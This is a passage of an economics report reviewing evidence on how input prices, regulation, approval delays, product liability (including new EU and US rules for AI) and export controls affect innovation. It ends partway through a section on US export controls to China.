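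When an input has good substitutes, a higher price mainly redirects invention. Cars kept improving as fuel became more expensive, and a fall in engine patents was roughly offset by work on other kinds of vehicle. When substitutes are poor, firms put more research into using less of the input, but new designs take years to reach the market. Until they do, the damage depends on how much of the input firms need and its share of their costs. Rare earths were hard to replace but cost most industries very little in total, so even a very large price increase left firms with enough money to look for alternatives.

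Nearly all of this evidence concerns inputs to products such as cars and appliances. A rise in the price of an input to research itself affects the pace of innovation more directly, because the same budget buys less research. Suppose laboratories spend 30 percent of their budget on specialised equipment and the rest on staff and other inputs. The table compares a tax that doubles the price of the equipment with a shortage that removes 90 percent of it. The calculations use a constant elasticity of substitution and hold the budget fixed under the tax and the amounts of all other inputs fixed under the shortage.

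| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in research if the equipment's price doubles | Fall in research if 90 percent of the equipment disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 percent | 90 percent |
| 0.5 | 21 percent | 73 percent |
| 1 | 19 percent | 50 percent |
| 2 | 15 percent | 37 percent |

The effect of the tax hardly depends on the elasticity. Laboratories can keep buying equipment by spending less on everything else, so their loss depends mostly on the equipment's share of the budget. In a shortage they cannot buy more equipment at any price, so their loss depends heavily on the elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.5 and an industry's research input grows by 4 percent a year, a permanent tax of this kind would eventually delay technology by about 6 years, and a permanent shortage by about 33. If researchers raised the elasticity from 0.5 to 1 by finding ways to replace the equipment, the loss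 from the shortage would shrink from 73 to 50 percent.

Computing power makes up a far larger share of an AI developer's costs than rare earths do of a carmaker's. Developers who run short of chips can look for ways to use them more efficiently, but this would probably cost them more than the rare earth case suggests.

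## How much do rules and approval requirements hold innovation back?

Rules can slow innovation even when money and inputs are plentiful. A company may have to spend staff time on compliance, wait for permission to sell a product, or drop it. The effect is hard to measure because most rules cover a whole industry, which leaves no similar exempt firms for comparison. The best-known estimate is based on French labour rules that apply only to firms above a certain size.

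### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its wage bill, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023) used this threshold to estimate how much invention such rules prevent. They matched patents to the 1994 to 2007 tax records of 182,347 firms that had 10 to 100 employees when they entered the data.

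The share of firms with a patent rises almost linearly with firm size, then drops sharply just below 50 employees. Above 50 it rises again, but less steeply. The dip suggests that firms near the 50-employee limit avoid inventions that would make them grow past it. This is weak evidence on its own, because firms that stay at 49 employees may simply be less ambitious.

Aghion and colleagues therefore also tested how firms respond when foreign demand for their products grows. For example, a firm that already exported cars to China in 2000 gained from the Chinese boom regardless of its own actions. The researchers identified which products each of 20,640 exporting manufacturers first exported and to which countries, then tracked those countries' imports of the same products from everywhere except France. A 10 percent larger market led to about 1.1 percent more patents roughly two years later.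 This pattern did not hold for firms with 45 to 49 employees, even when the researchers allowed for a separate trend in each firm.

### From one threshold to the whole economy

Both tests concern firms near the limit. To estimate the loss for the whole country, the study uses a model in which the rules act like a tax at rate T on the profits of firms with 50 or more employees. For each product it sells, a large firm then innovates at a fraction

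(1 − T)^(1/(h − 1))

of the rate it would choose without the rules. The number h measures how steeply research costs rise as a firm tries to invent faster, and it equals 1 divided by the elasticity of patents with respect to research. Aghion and colleagues set h at 1.5, which makes the exponent 2. A firm just below the limit loses more, because adding one more product would bring the tax on all its profits.

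In the data, patents rise with firm size about 5.1 percent less steeply above 50 employees than below 45. Setting (1 − T)² equal to 0.949 gives a tax, T, of 2.6 percent. In the model, a tax of that size reduces total innovation by 5.7 percent. About four-fifths of the loss comes from existing firms innovating less, and about a tenth from fewer new firms.

In this model, the rules reduce French growth from 1.72 to 1.62 percent a year. The reduction is permanent because the model, like Romer's, assumes that ideas do not get harder to find. If they do, the same loss lowers the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. In an industry whose research input grows by 4 percent a year, technology would eventually be about a year and a half behind where it would have been without the rules.

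The estimated 5.7 percent loss is much less certain than the dip below 50 employees. The two slopes differ by less than one standard error, so chance alone could explain the flattening. When Aghion and colleagues drew 100,000 pairs of slopes to reflect this uncertainty, the middle half of the results showed losses of 1.0 to 10.5 percent. Based on the same margins of error, about one draw in five would show no loss.

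The loss also depends on h, falling to 2.9 percent when h is 2 and rising to 9.2 percent when h is 1.3. An h of 2, which comes from studies of mostly very large US companies, means that 1 percent more research yields 0.5 percent more patents. Aghion and colleagues use 1.5, which means about 0.67 percent more patents. They based it on the 2016 version of the study by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, which covered British firms closer in size to the French ones. For exporting manufacturers, which innovate more than other firms, the model gives a loss of about 15 percent. These figures leave out the benefits of the rules, such as greater trust between workers and managers.

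### Small inventions and large ones

The French rules seem to discourage only incremental inventions. The dip below 50 employees is barely visible among the most-cited tenth of patents, and when demand grows, firms near the limit increase these patents about as much as other firms do. Aghion and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured how much each patent's text differed from that of earlier patents.

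Suppose a firm with 49 employees makes €1 million a year in profit, and the rules would cost it 2.6 percent of its profits if it grew past the limit. If an invention raised profits by €20,000 but took the firm past the limit, the rules would cost it about €26,500, so it would be better off without the invention. If the invention raised profits by €300,000, the rules would cost about €34,000, and the invention would still be well worth having. Allowing for both small and large inventions reduces the estimated loss only slightly, to 5.3 percent. Firms near the limit also responded to growing demand with more patents on automation, as the theory of induced innovation predicts when workers become more expensive.

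Other studies of labour rules have found different effects. Griffith and Macartney (2014), whom Aghion and colleagues cite, compared the subsidiaries of multinational companies and found that strict job protection reduced radical inventions but not incremental ones. Another study found that US state laws against unfair dismissal increased innovation, perhaps because workers put more effort into new ideas when their employer cannot easily dismiss them afterwards.

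The French threshold may also be a poor guide to safety rules. A safety rule usually applies to a product, so a firm can't avoid it by staying small. It can block sales for months or years, whereas the French rules take a small share of profits. It may also burden the newest products most, because regulators have no precedent to follow. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first medical device of its kind spent 34 percent (7.2 months) longer in US approval than later ones. She estimates that such a delay adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. A safety rule that exempted small developers would, like the French threshold, give them a reason to stay below the limit, but the size of the effect would depend on what the rule required.

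### Waiting for approval

An approval requirement delays each product by the length of the review, which is a level effect. It can also reduce the number of products, because delayed sales are worth less to companies. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a ten-month wait lowers the present value of those sales by about 8 percent. If the elasticities of 0.25 to 1.5 that Filson and colleagues found for drugs apply, companies would launch 2 to 11 percent fewer products, not counting the effect of testing costs.

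Economists first studied this question with drugs. In 1962 the US Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Sam Peltzman (1973) found that launches fell from about 43 new drugs a year in the decade before the law to 16 a year in the decade after it, and he attributed most of the fall to the law. But launches had started to decline before 1962, and they declined in Britain too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the two countries and found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain during the 1960s. This suggests that the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. The fall in launches also overstates the harm to patients if some of the drugs the law kept off the market did not work.

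More recent evidence comes from medical devices for which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its rules. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Companies generally need clinical evidence before they can sell a Class III device. For a Class II device, they usually have to show only that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and for Class I they mostly just register their factory. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, dealing with the FDA cost an average of $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

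In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, and compared them with similar devices whose class did not change. The two groups had followed similar trends for a decade before the change, when companies filed about eight patents a year on each reclassified type. Afterward, companies filed 140 to 337 percent more patents on the reclassified devices, depending on the comparison group. If approval costs fell as the survey suggests, this implies an elasticity of patents with respect to approval costs of 0.8 to 1.3.

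The new patents also received two to three times as many citations. Patenting rose gradually, as would be expected if companies were starting new research. Applications to sell devices jumped immediately, partly because companies had products ready or already on sale in Europe. Rogers found no sign that inventors had switched from working on similar types of device.

The FDA also moved a larger number of devices from Class II to Class I. Patents on these devices rose by 62 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant against Rogers's preferred comparison group. Serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly after the first kind of change. They fell after the move to Class I, perhaps because Class I devices have less protection from lawsuits. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Matthew Fiedler doubts the safety results because the FDA began to collect many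 more types of injury report between 1991 and 1996, shortly before many of the devices moved to Class I.

He also doubts that the increase in patents would carry over to other Class III devices. The FDA chose established products that had turned out to be less dangerous than the rest of their class, so testing probably added cost without giving buyers much information. For a new and risky device, a demanding review can increase sales by giving doctors a reason to trust it. The study is therefore strong evidence that outdated rules can suppress a lot of invention, but much weaker evidence about rules for products whose dangers are still unknown.

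Europe has moved in the opposite direction, adopting stricter medical device rules in 2017. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) reports that manufacturers typically wait 19 to 22 months for a certificate after applying. In surveys, manufacturers say they now seek their first approvals and launch new products outside the EU. This delays treatment for European patients but need not reduce invention worldwide. On invention itself, the review relies on an economic model, which estimates that three extra years of market protection for high-risk devices would raise development work aimed at the EU by 6 to 13 percent. Because the model estimates the effect of compensating for delay, it measures the harm from the 2017 rules only indirectly.

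### When the wait becomes too long

The effect of a delay may not be proportional to its length. A company that aims for a return of 15 to 25 percent can accept a delay that lowers the return from 30 to 20 percent, but will cancel the project if a longer delay lowers the return to 10 percent. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* cites two studies that fit this pattern. One found that new food products could still earn an average return of about 21 percent when approval took 12 to 18 months. The other found that companies developing genetically modified crops suspended further investment when decisions took more than six years.

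Nuclear technology came close to a complete stop in the US, and how much regulation contributed is disputed. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and US regulators did not approve construction of another until 2012. Safety rules multiplied in the 1970s, and builders often had to alter half-finished plants while paying interest on their debt. But orders had collapsed before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, as electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected and interest rates rose.

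Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the increase in nuclear plant construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. They attributed only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings to safety rules. These findings don't settle the dispute over regulation's role, because a rule change can force workers to redo their work, and the added cost is then counted as supervision and low productivity. Regulation probably made a struggling industry's problems much worse, but no study has convincingly separated its effect from the effects of weak demand, expensive credit and poor management.

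### Data protection, apps and investors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how companies can collect and use personal data and lets people see and delete what companies hold about them. Unlike an approval rule, it does not make companies wait for permission.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. GDPR, the EU's privacy law, caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Many of the apps that disappeared may have had few users, but NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40 percent. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the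 long run the law reduces both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third, not counting any gain in privacy.

The timing of the fall suggests that GDPR caused it, but the law covers any app with users in the EU, so it is hard to find unaffected apps for comparison. Apps are also unusually sensitive to compliance costs. A few thousand euros of legal work can stop a hobbyist from releasing an app, but would hardly affect a product that costs millions to develop.

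NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises a study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin, Mario Leccese and Liad Wagman of 97,717 venture capital deals in the United States and 24 EU countries between 2014 and 2019. After GDPR took effect, the number of EU deals led by US investors fell by 21 percent relative to US deals, and the amount invested fell by 13 percent. The researchers put the loss at about $1.6 billion a year. The decline was steepest for companies that rely on data and for those raising money for the first time, and it gradually eased.

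Investment by EU investors did not fall significantly, so a general slump in European technology is an unlikely explanation. However, the 21 percent probably overstates the loss of American money, because the study classifies deals by lead investor and US investors joined more European deals as junior partners of local investors. If some US investors moved their money from Europe to American companies, the comparison with US deals also counts that shift twice. The results concern funding, and the effect on invention depends on what the missing companies would have achieved. Jia and Wagman acknowledge support from the Data Catalyst Institute, a think tank on data policy.

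GDPR seems to have hurt small companies most. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) describes a study of 61 countries in which firms heavily exposed to EU markets lost 8 percent of their profits on average. Small technology firms lost more, while large providers of IT services had no significant decline. The paper also cites evidence that some firms turned from radical inventions to small improvements after GDPR, the reverse of what happened near the French threshold.

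### Can rules increase innovation?

In 1995, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules lead firms to inventions that offset some or all of the cost of compliance, an idea known as the Porter hypothesis. The weak version, that rules lead to some invention, has reasonable support. For example, Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre (2016) found that the EU's carbon market raised low-carbon patenting among the companies it covered by as much as 10 percent, without reducing their other patenting.

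The strong version holds that rules make firms more competitive than they would otherwise have been. Critics object that firms would adopt profitable inventions without a rule. Supporters reply that managers overlook opportunities, that a lasting rule makes it safer to invest in new technology, and that common standards create larger markets. Each of these can happen, but the strong version remains contested as a general claim.

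Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, from a research centre at the London School of Economics, argue that regulation does not explain Europe's lag behind the United States. They compared research spending as a share of national income in 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 and estimated how much of the gap between the EU and the United States each of six factors explains. Regulation explained 1.7 percent, with a margin of error from −4.0 to 9.7 percent. Fragmented capital markets explained 51 percent, the mix of industries 48 percent and public research spending 34 percent.

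The method is not well suited to the question. The shares of the six factors add up to about 155 percent, so the 1.7 percent cannot be read as part of a 100 percent total. The measure of regulation is a general index of product market rules, which was not designed to capture laws such as GDPR. Regulation may also work through the other factors. If GDPR drives American investors away, the method attributes the damage to a lack of venture capital. Public research spending is part of total research spending, so it is bound to explain some of the gap.

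The result also conflicts less with the French estimate than it seems to, because rules can noticeably reduce research and still explain little of the gap in research spending between Europe and the United States. The EU spent about 2.2 percent of its income on research in 2021 to 2023, and the United States spent about 3.6 percent. If rules had cut European research by 5.7 percent, they would account for roughly a tenth of that gap, which is just above the top of that result's margin of error.

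Tomić and Dragičević also compared patent applications at the European Patent Office before and after three EU policies. Because companies file many patents of little value, they repeated the comparison using only patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three.

| Policy and technology | Growth in EU patents | Growth in US patents | EU, international patents only | US, international patents only |
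|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, privacy and security | 23 percent | 47 percent | 71 percent | 44 percent |
| Green Deal, climate technology | 20 percent | 3 percent | 21 percent | 8 percent |
| AI Act, core AI methods | 98 percent | 79 percent | 127 percent | 105 percent |

They treat the international patents as the better ones and conclude that GDPR did not reduce serious innovation. But an invention by people in three countries is not necessarily better than one from a single laboratory, and such teams may be more common in Europe because its countries are small and close together. The choice of technologies is a larger problem. A privacy law creates demand for encryption and security, so patents in these fields could rise while companies that depend on personal data invent less. The Green Deal came with large subsidies for the technologies in the comparison, and Tomić and Dragičević accept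 that they cannot separate the effect of the subsidies from that of the rules.

The paper's finding that EU patents never fell in absolute terms is also a weak test, because patents in all three fields were growing quickly around the world. A policy could have greatly slowed Europe's growth without causing a decline. When the researchers instead estimated GDPR's effect by comparing Europe with a weighted mix of other countries, Europe's share of patents in privacy and security was 4.6 percentage points lower than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant.

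### The EU AI Act so far

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as in medical devices. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The table's comparison has only one year of data after the proposal, 2021 itself, so it can at most show how companies reacted to the prospect of a law. Many other things changed in AI at the same time.

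*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) looked for effects of the Act's announcement on AI-enabled medical devices. In six years of data, it found no lasting, statistically significant change in approvals, patents or venture funding, except for a difference between EU and non-EU countries in one data source. This is some evidence against a large early effect, but companies had little reason to change their plans while the main requirements were years away.

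The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to begin in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for AI built into products. An amendment that won final approval on 29 June 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as the systems behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, but no study has yet measured their effect on the pace of AI development.

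More visibly, EU regulation leads companies to withhold products. In 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next multimodal models in the EU, and Apple held back some AI features there. Both cited European rules in general rather than the AI Act alone. As with medical devices, such decisions delay Europeans' access to the technology much more clearly than they delay its development.

### Is uncertainty worse than the rules themselves?

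Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that uncertainty about rules does far more harm than the rules themselves. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a project that will be worth $120 million under light rules and $90 million under strict ones, and both are equally likely. Investing now brings an expected gain of $5 million. If the company waits a year to learn the rules and invests only if they are light, its expected gain is $10 million, or about $9 million in today's money at an interest rate of 10 percent. So the company waits, although it would invest at once under a known rule that made the project worth $105 million, the average of the two outcomes.

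In the same example, however, the company never invests if it is certain that the rules will be strict. Uncertainty is worse than a moderate rule but better than a prohibitive one, so the general claim cannot be right for every rule. The evidence doesn't establish the claim either. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite studies in which uncertainty reduced investment and patenting, but these studies do not measure the harm from uncertainty and the harm from rules on the same scale, and one of them concerns uncertainty about monetary policy.

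The harm from delay is also hard to separate from the harm from uncertainty, because slow approval processes are usually unpredictable. The best evidence that clarity matters on its own comes from medical devices. The extra delay for the first device of its kind shrank when the FDA published objective guidance that clarified its requirements without removing them.

Governments can create uncertainty by relaxing rules as well as by adding them. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen make this point about President Trump's 2025 order to challenge state AI laws, which left companies unsure which laws would survive. The postponement of the AI Act also created uncertainty. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that legislators wanted technical standards to be ready before the obligations began, and EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* presents the amendment as a source of legal certainty. The delay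 did spare companies from having to follow requirements before they knew how to meet them. But final approval came only about five weeks before the original deadline, after companies preparing on time had already spent money earlier than necessary, and it gave those that had waited more reason to doubt the next deadline.

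## Does legal liability chill innovation?

An approval rule can stop a product before it harms anyone, whereas liability law makes a company pay after the harm has happened. Under a negligence rule, victims must show that the company was careless, while strict liability only requires them to show that its product was defective and caused the harm. Michael Porter thought that environmental rules could encourage invention, but in 1990 he called for an overhaul of the US liability system because he believed it held innovation back (Galasso and Luo, 2024, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*). Only a few large studies have tested this belief. Most contradict it, but one found a severe loss of invention.

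### Lower profits and safer designs

Liability reduces the profit a company can expect from a new product, but it can also make a safer design more valuable. Suppose a product would earn its maker $100 million before damages, and further research could halve the harm it causes. The table shows what that research is worth, before subtracting its cost.

| Expected damages for the original design | Profit from the original design | Profit from the safer design | Value of the research |
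|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $80 million | $90 million | $10 million |
| $100 million | 0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| $160 million | 0 (not sold) | $20 million | $20 million |
| $200 million | 0 (not sold) | 0 | 0 |

Up to $100 million, higher damages make the research more valuable because it saves the company more. Above $100 million, the company would not sell the original design, and the safer one earns less as damages rise. At $200 million, the company has no reason to work on either.

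*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that among large US manufacturers in the 1980s, firms with higher liability costs did more research and launched more new products when those costs were low or moderate, but the relationship turned negative when costs were very high. It estimated that liability raised the average firm's research relative to sales by 15 percent. The link was stronger for research on products than on production processes, which makes sense if firms were trying to make their products safer. However, the study compares different firms instead of following a change in the law. A company that launches many untried products is likely to do more research and pay more for liability insurance, so the 15 percent may overstate the effect of liability.

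### Caps on what doctors must pay

Many US states have capped the damages patients can win for pain and suffering. Supporters of these caps argue that fear of lawsuits makes doctors avoid new technology. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, tested this by comparing medical device patents in states that introduced caps with patents in states that did not. In a brief with the same title, Galasso and Luo (2018) report that the caps reduced patents by about 14 percent between 1985 and 2005.

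They explain this with a model in which a doctor chooses between devices. A cap makes the doctor more willing to use a risky device that could greatly help patients. It also makes the doctor less willing to buy a low-risk device of limited benefit whose main appeal is preventing lawsuits. If the second effect is larger, device makers lose sales and invent less. The data support this explanation. Patents fell much more in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and hardly at all in dentistry and optics. The caps also had no effect on patents for non-medical measuring instruments.

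The loss of important inventions was probably smaller than 14 percent, because the caps did not affect the number of the highest-quality patents. The effect of a nationwide cap is also unclear. Device makers sell across the country, so one state's cap should barely change their market, yet most of the fall in patents came from inventors in the state that passed the cap. Many of these inventors were practising doctors, whose own liability had changed.

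### When suppliers walk away

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading US maker of artificial jaw joints. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of material from the chemical company DuPont, which earned a few thousand dollars from the joints in total. Surgeons then found that the joints were breaking up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients sued DuPont instead, because it could afford to pay. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

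Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. About 60 percent of suppliers in an industry survey refused to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others required customers to agree to cover any legal costs and prove they had the insurance to do so.

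*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) uses a difference-in-differences design to compare implants with other medical devices before and after 1990. It leaves out jaw and breast implants, where the failures themselves could have discouraged inventors. An earlier draft (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to patents on other devices. Patents on polymers, the type of material DuPont supplied, did not fall, even at DuPont. Polymer revenue from implants was only 0.005 percent of that from other industries, so losing these customers gave suppliers little reason to invent less.

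Some device companies may have moved their research from implants to other devices, which would make the fall look larger than it was. When Galasso and Luo left out companies that patented in both areas, the estimate shrank by only 17 percent. A more serious concern is that implant patents were already falling in 1990, two years before the Dow companies left, so implant makers may also have worried about their own liability or about losing patients' trust. But patents by US firms fell relative to those by foreign firms, which faced the same liability rules when they sold in the US but had better access to foreign materials. This suggests that the loss of suppliers explains a good part of the fall.

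In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability as long as they did not help design or make the implants. Implant patents recovered four to five years later, though other changes may have contributed. They did not rise above their earlier trend to make up for the missing years, which suggests that most of the missing inventions were lost rather than delayed.

### Lawsuits against device makers

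Galasso and Luo's 2024 study follows 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020 and looks at large cases in which federal courts combine many patients' claims against a manufacturer. In a year without such a case, a firm had a 37 percent chance of applying to launch a new device in a category where it was sued at some point. During a case, the chance fell by about 40 percent, to roughly 22 percent. Launches by rival firms in the same category fell by about half as much. A typical case lasted seven years, so a defendant lost nearly three years' worth of launches in that category unless it made up for them later.

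The defendants launched as many devices as before in other categories, and their launches in the affected category recovered around the second year after the case ended. Their patenting did not slow, and they filed more patents on safety during the lawsuits. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the reported problems with devices they launched during and after the lawsuits. This is encouraging evidence of greater safety, but it is incomplete because Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device.

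Lawsuits often follow product failures, and the failures themselves could reduce launches, so the study used differences in litigation that had little to do with a device's safety. Between 1999 and 2019, US regulators kept 5.8 million reports of device problems in a database that the public could not search. Lawyers look for clients in public reports, so devices with many hidden reports faced fewer lawsuits than their records would suggest. The study also used a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that patients could not use state law to challenge designs that had passed the strictest federal review. Estimates based on either the hidden reports or the ruling show an even larger fall in launches. But the fall is only half as large when the study compares very similar devices from the same firm in the same year.

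Part of the delay may come from the legal process itself. A patient's lawyer can present a redesigned product as evidence that the original was defective, so companies' lawyers advise caution about redesigns while a case is open. Shorter cases could bring safer products to market sooner without reducing victims' compensation.

### What decides the direction

All three findings by Galasso and Luo can be true because liability affects doctors, device makers and suppliers differently. Doctors who fear being sued buy safer devices, which increases the reward for inventing them. Device makers that are being sued postpone launches but keep working on safer designs. A supplier that earns a few cents per device has little to gain from staying in the market and no control over the design. The threat of lawsuits can encourage research even if actual lawsuits delay products.

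Liability is therefore more likely to encourage innovation when it falls on someone who can reduce the harm. Vitek could have changed its jaw joint, whereas DuPont could only refuse to sell the material. If nobody knows how to make a product safer, liability adds to a company's costs without leading to more safety research, even if the company controls the design.

Insurance also matters, because it turns a small chance of ruin into a regular expense. But an insurer and the company it insures have to agree on how large the risk is. That was difficult after Vitek's bankruptcy, which may be why many suppliers left instead of raising their prices or asking their customers to cover the risk. Leaving also cost them almost nothing, whereas a company that makes only heart valves would lose its whole business.

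### European law on AI liability

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) imposes strict liability for software, including AI systems, that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, but a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Developers change their AI systems often, so the new rules could soon cover many existing systems.

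Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, loss of private data, and damage to property, except property used only for work. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company that loses money because of a faulty AI system has to rely on its contract or on other laws.

The victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but the directive makes this easier. A court will presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. It will also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. This last presumption could considerably help people harmed by AI systems, since even developers often cannot explain a particular output. The company can try to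 rebut any of these presumptions.

Liability also extends along the supply chain. If a start-up builds a medical chatbot on another company's AI model and a defect in the model injures a patient, the patient can claim the full amount from either company. The model's developer is not liable if it proves that the start-up's design or instructions caused the defect. The companies can agree on who pays, but no contract can limit what the victim can claim. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

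A developer is also not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries can remove this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and several are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only three of the 27 had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait for a national law before they can use the new rules against a company.

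### American law on AI liability

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and no federal statute specifically covers harm from AI. Victims therefore sue under general rules on negligence, defective products and consumer protection. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Private plaintiffs brought five more complaints that week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, announced three negligence suits that month, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Texas has also sued the company and its chief executive, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). These cases will help decide how far existing law covers chatbots.

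The AI LEAD Act, a bill Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let victims sue in every state under federal law. Congress has not passed it. PolicyRisk lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a product that was dangerous when sold. The bill would limit strict liability if the company using the AI system made a major change without permission. It would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, so companies would still face different rules in different states.

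Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in autumn 2026, senators from both parties also called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models. They wanted to give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by AI agents.

### How AI developers compare

Like the device makers, AI developers can reduce the harm they are held liable for, because they design their models and can often change them after release. The EU directive strengthens their incentive to do so by holding companies responsible for failing to provide safety updates while they still control the software. The American lawsuits also target a developer over its own chatbot. Much of the alleged harm comes from conversations with children or vulnerable adults, which developers can probably make safer through training, age checks and better responses to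 signs of distress.

But a developer that sells access to a general-purpose model also resembles DuPont. It supplies many industries, and some of its customers are start-ups that could not pay a large damages award. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where suppliers might withdraw from risky uses. If medical chatbots brought in little revenue, for example, a model's developer could forbid customers to build them. The developer's own research would hardly suffer, but the start-ups would lose an input they need. The EU's defence for component makers reduces this risk but does not remove it. DuPont had similar protection under US law and won in court, but it still spent ten years defending itself.

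A developer can also withhold a product from a whole market, as Meta and Apple did with AI features in the EU. American companies would find it much harder to do this in the United States.

AI probably meets the insurance condition least well. Insurers have few past claims to base prices on, and EU countries are not allowed to cap what a victim can recover under the directive. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover software, lost data and psychological injury. The largest developers can pay ordinary claims themselves, but many start-ups can't. Liability gives a developer too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, because the company couldn't pay the excess.

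If AI follows the pattern of medical devices, lawsuits will delay particular products much more than the research behind them. But lawsuits may affect research more in AI than in devices. The device companies in the study were large, and most of their products faced no lawsuits, so they could keep paying for research. An AI developer may depend on a single model for most of its sales and its investors' confidence, so a lawsuit that kept that model off the market could leave the developer with less money for computing power.

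## Do export controls slow innovation in the country they target?

Under an export control, a government stops its own companies, and sometimes foreign ones that use its technology, from selling certain goods to a rival country without a licence. Taxes, approval rules and liability law, by contrast, mostly affect companies in the country that adopts them, or those that want to sell there. The United States has increasingly used export controls against China to protect its technological lead. Critics argue that the controls push Chinese companies to invent what they can no longer buy.

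In theory, export controls could either slow or speed up innovation in the country they target. A firm that loses access to a foreign machine may have to abandon research that depended on it. But domestic suppliers gain customers that foreign rivals used to serve, which makes inventing a replacement more profitable. Studies of Chinese firms have found both increases and decreases in innovation.

### A rule on goods

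In July 2006 the US government published a draft rule restricting exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft covered 77 product categories. After companies commented, officials dropped 18 of them, and the final rule of June 2007 covered the other 59. Exporters needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that a product was for military use in China. Many could not tell which Chinese firms had military ties, so they avoided any they were unsure about.

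*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported controlled goods before 2007 with firms that had imported only goods dropped from the controls. Relative to the second group, the first group's imports of controlled goods fell by 89.5 percent from the United States and by 55.4 percent from all countries combined, so these firms did not make up the loss elsewhere. Yet their research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent relative to the second group.

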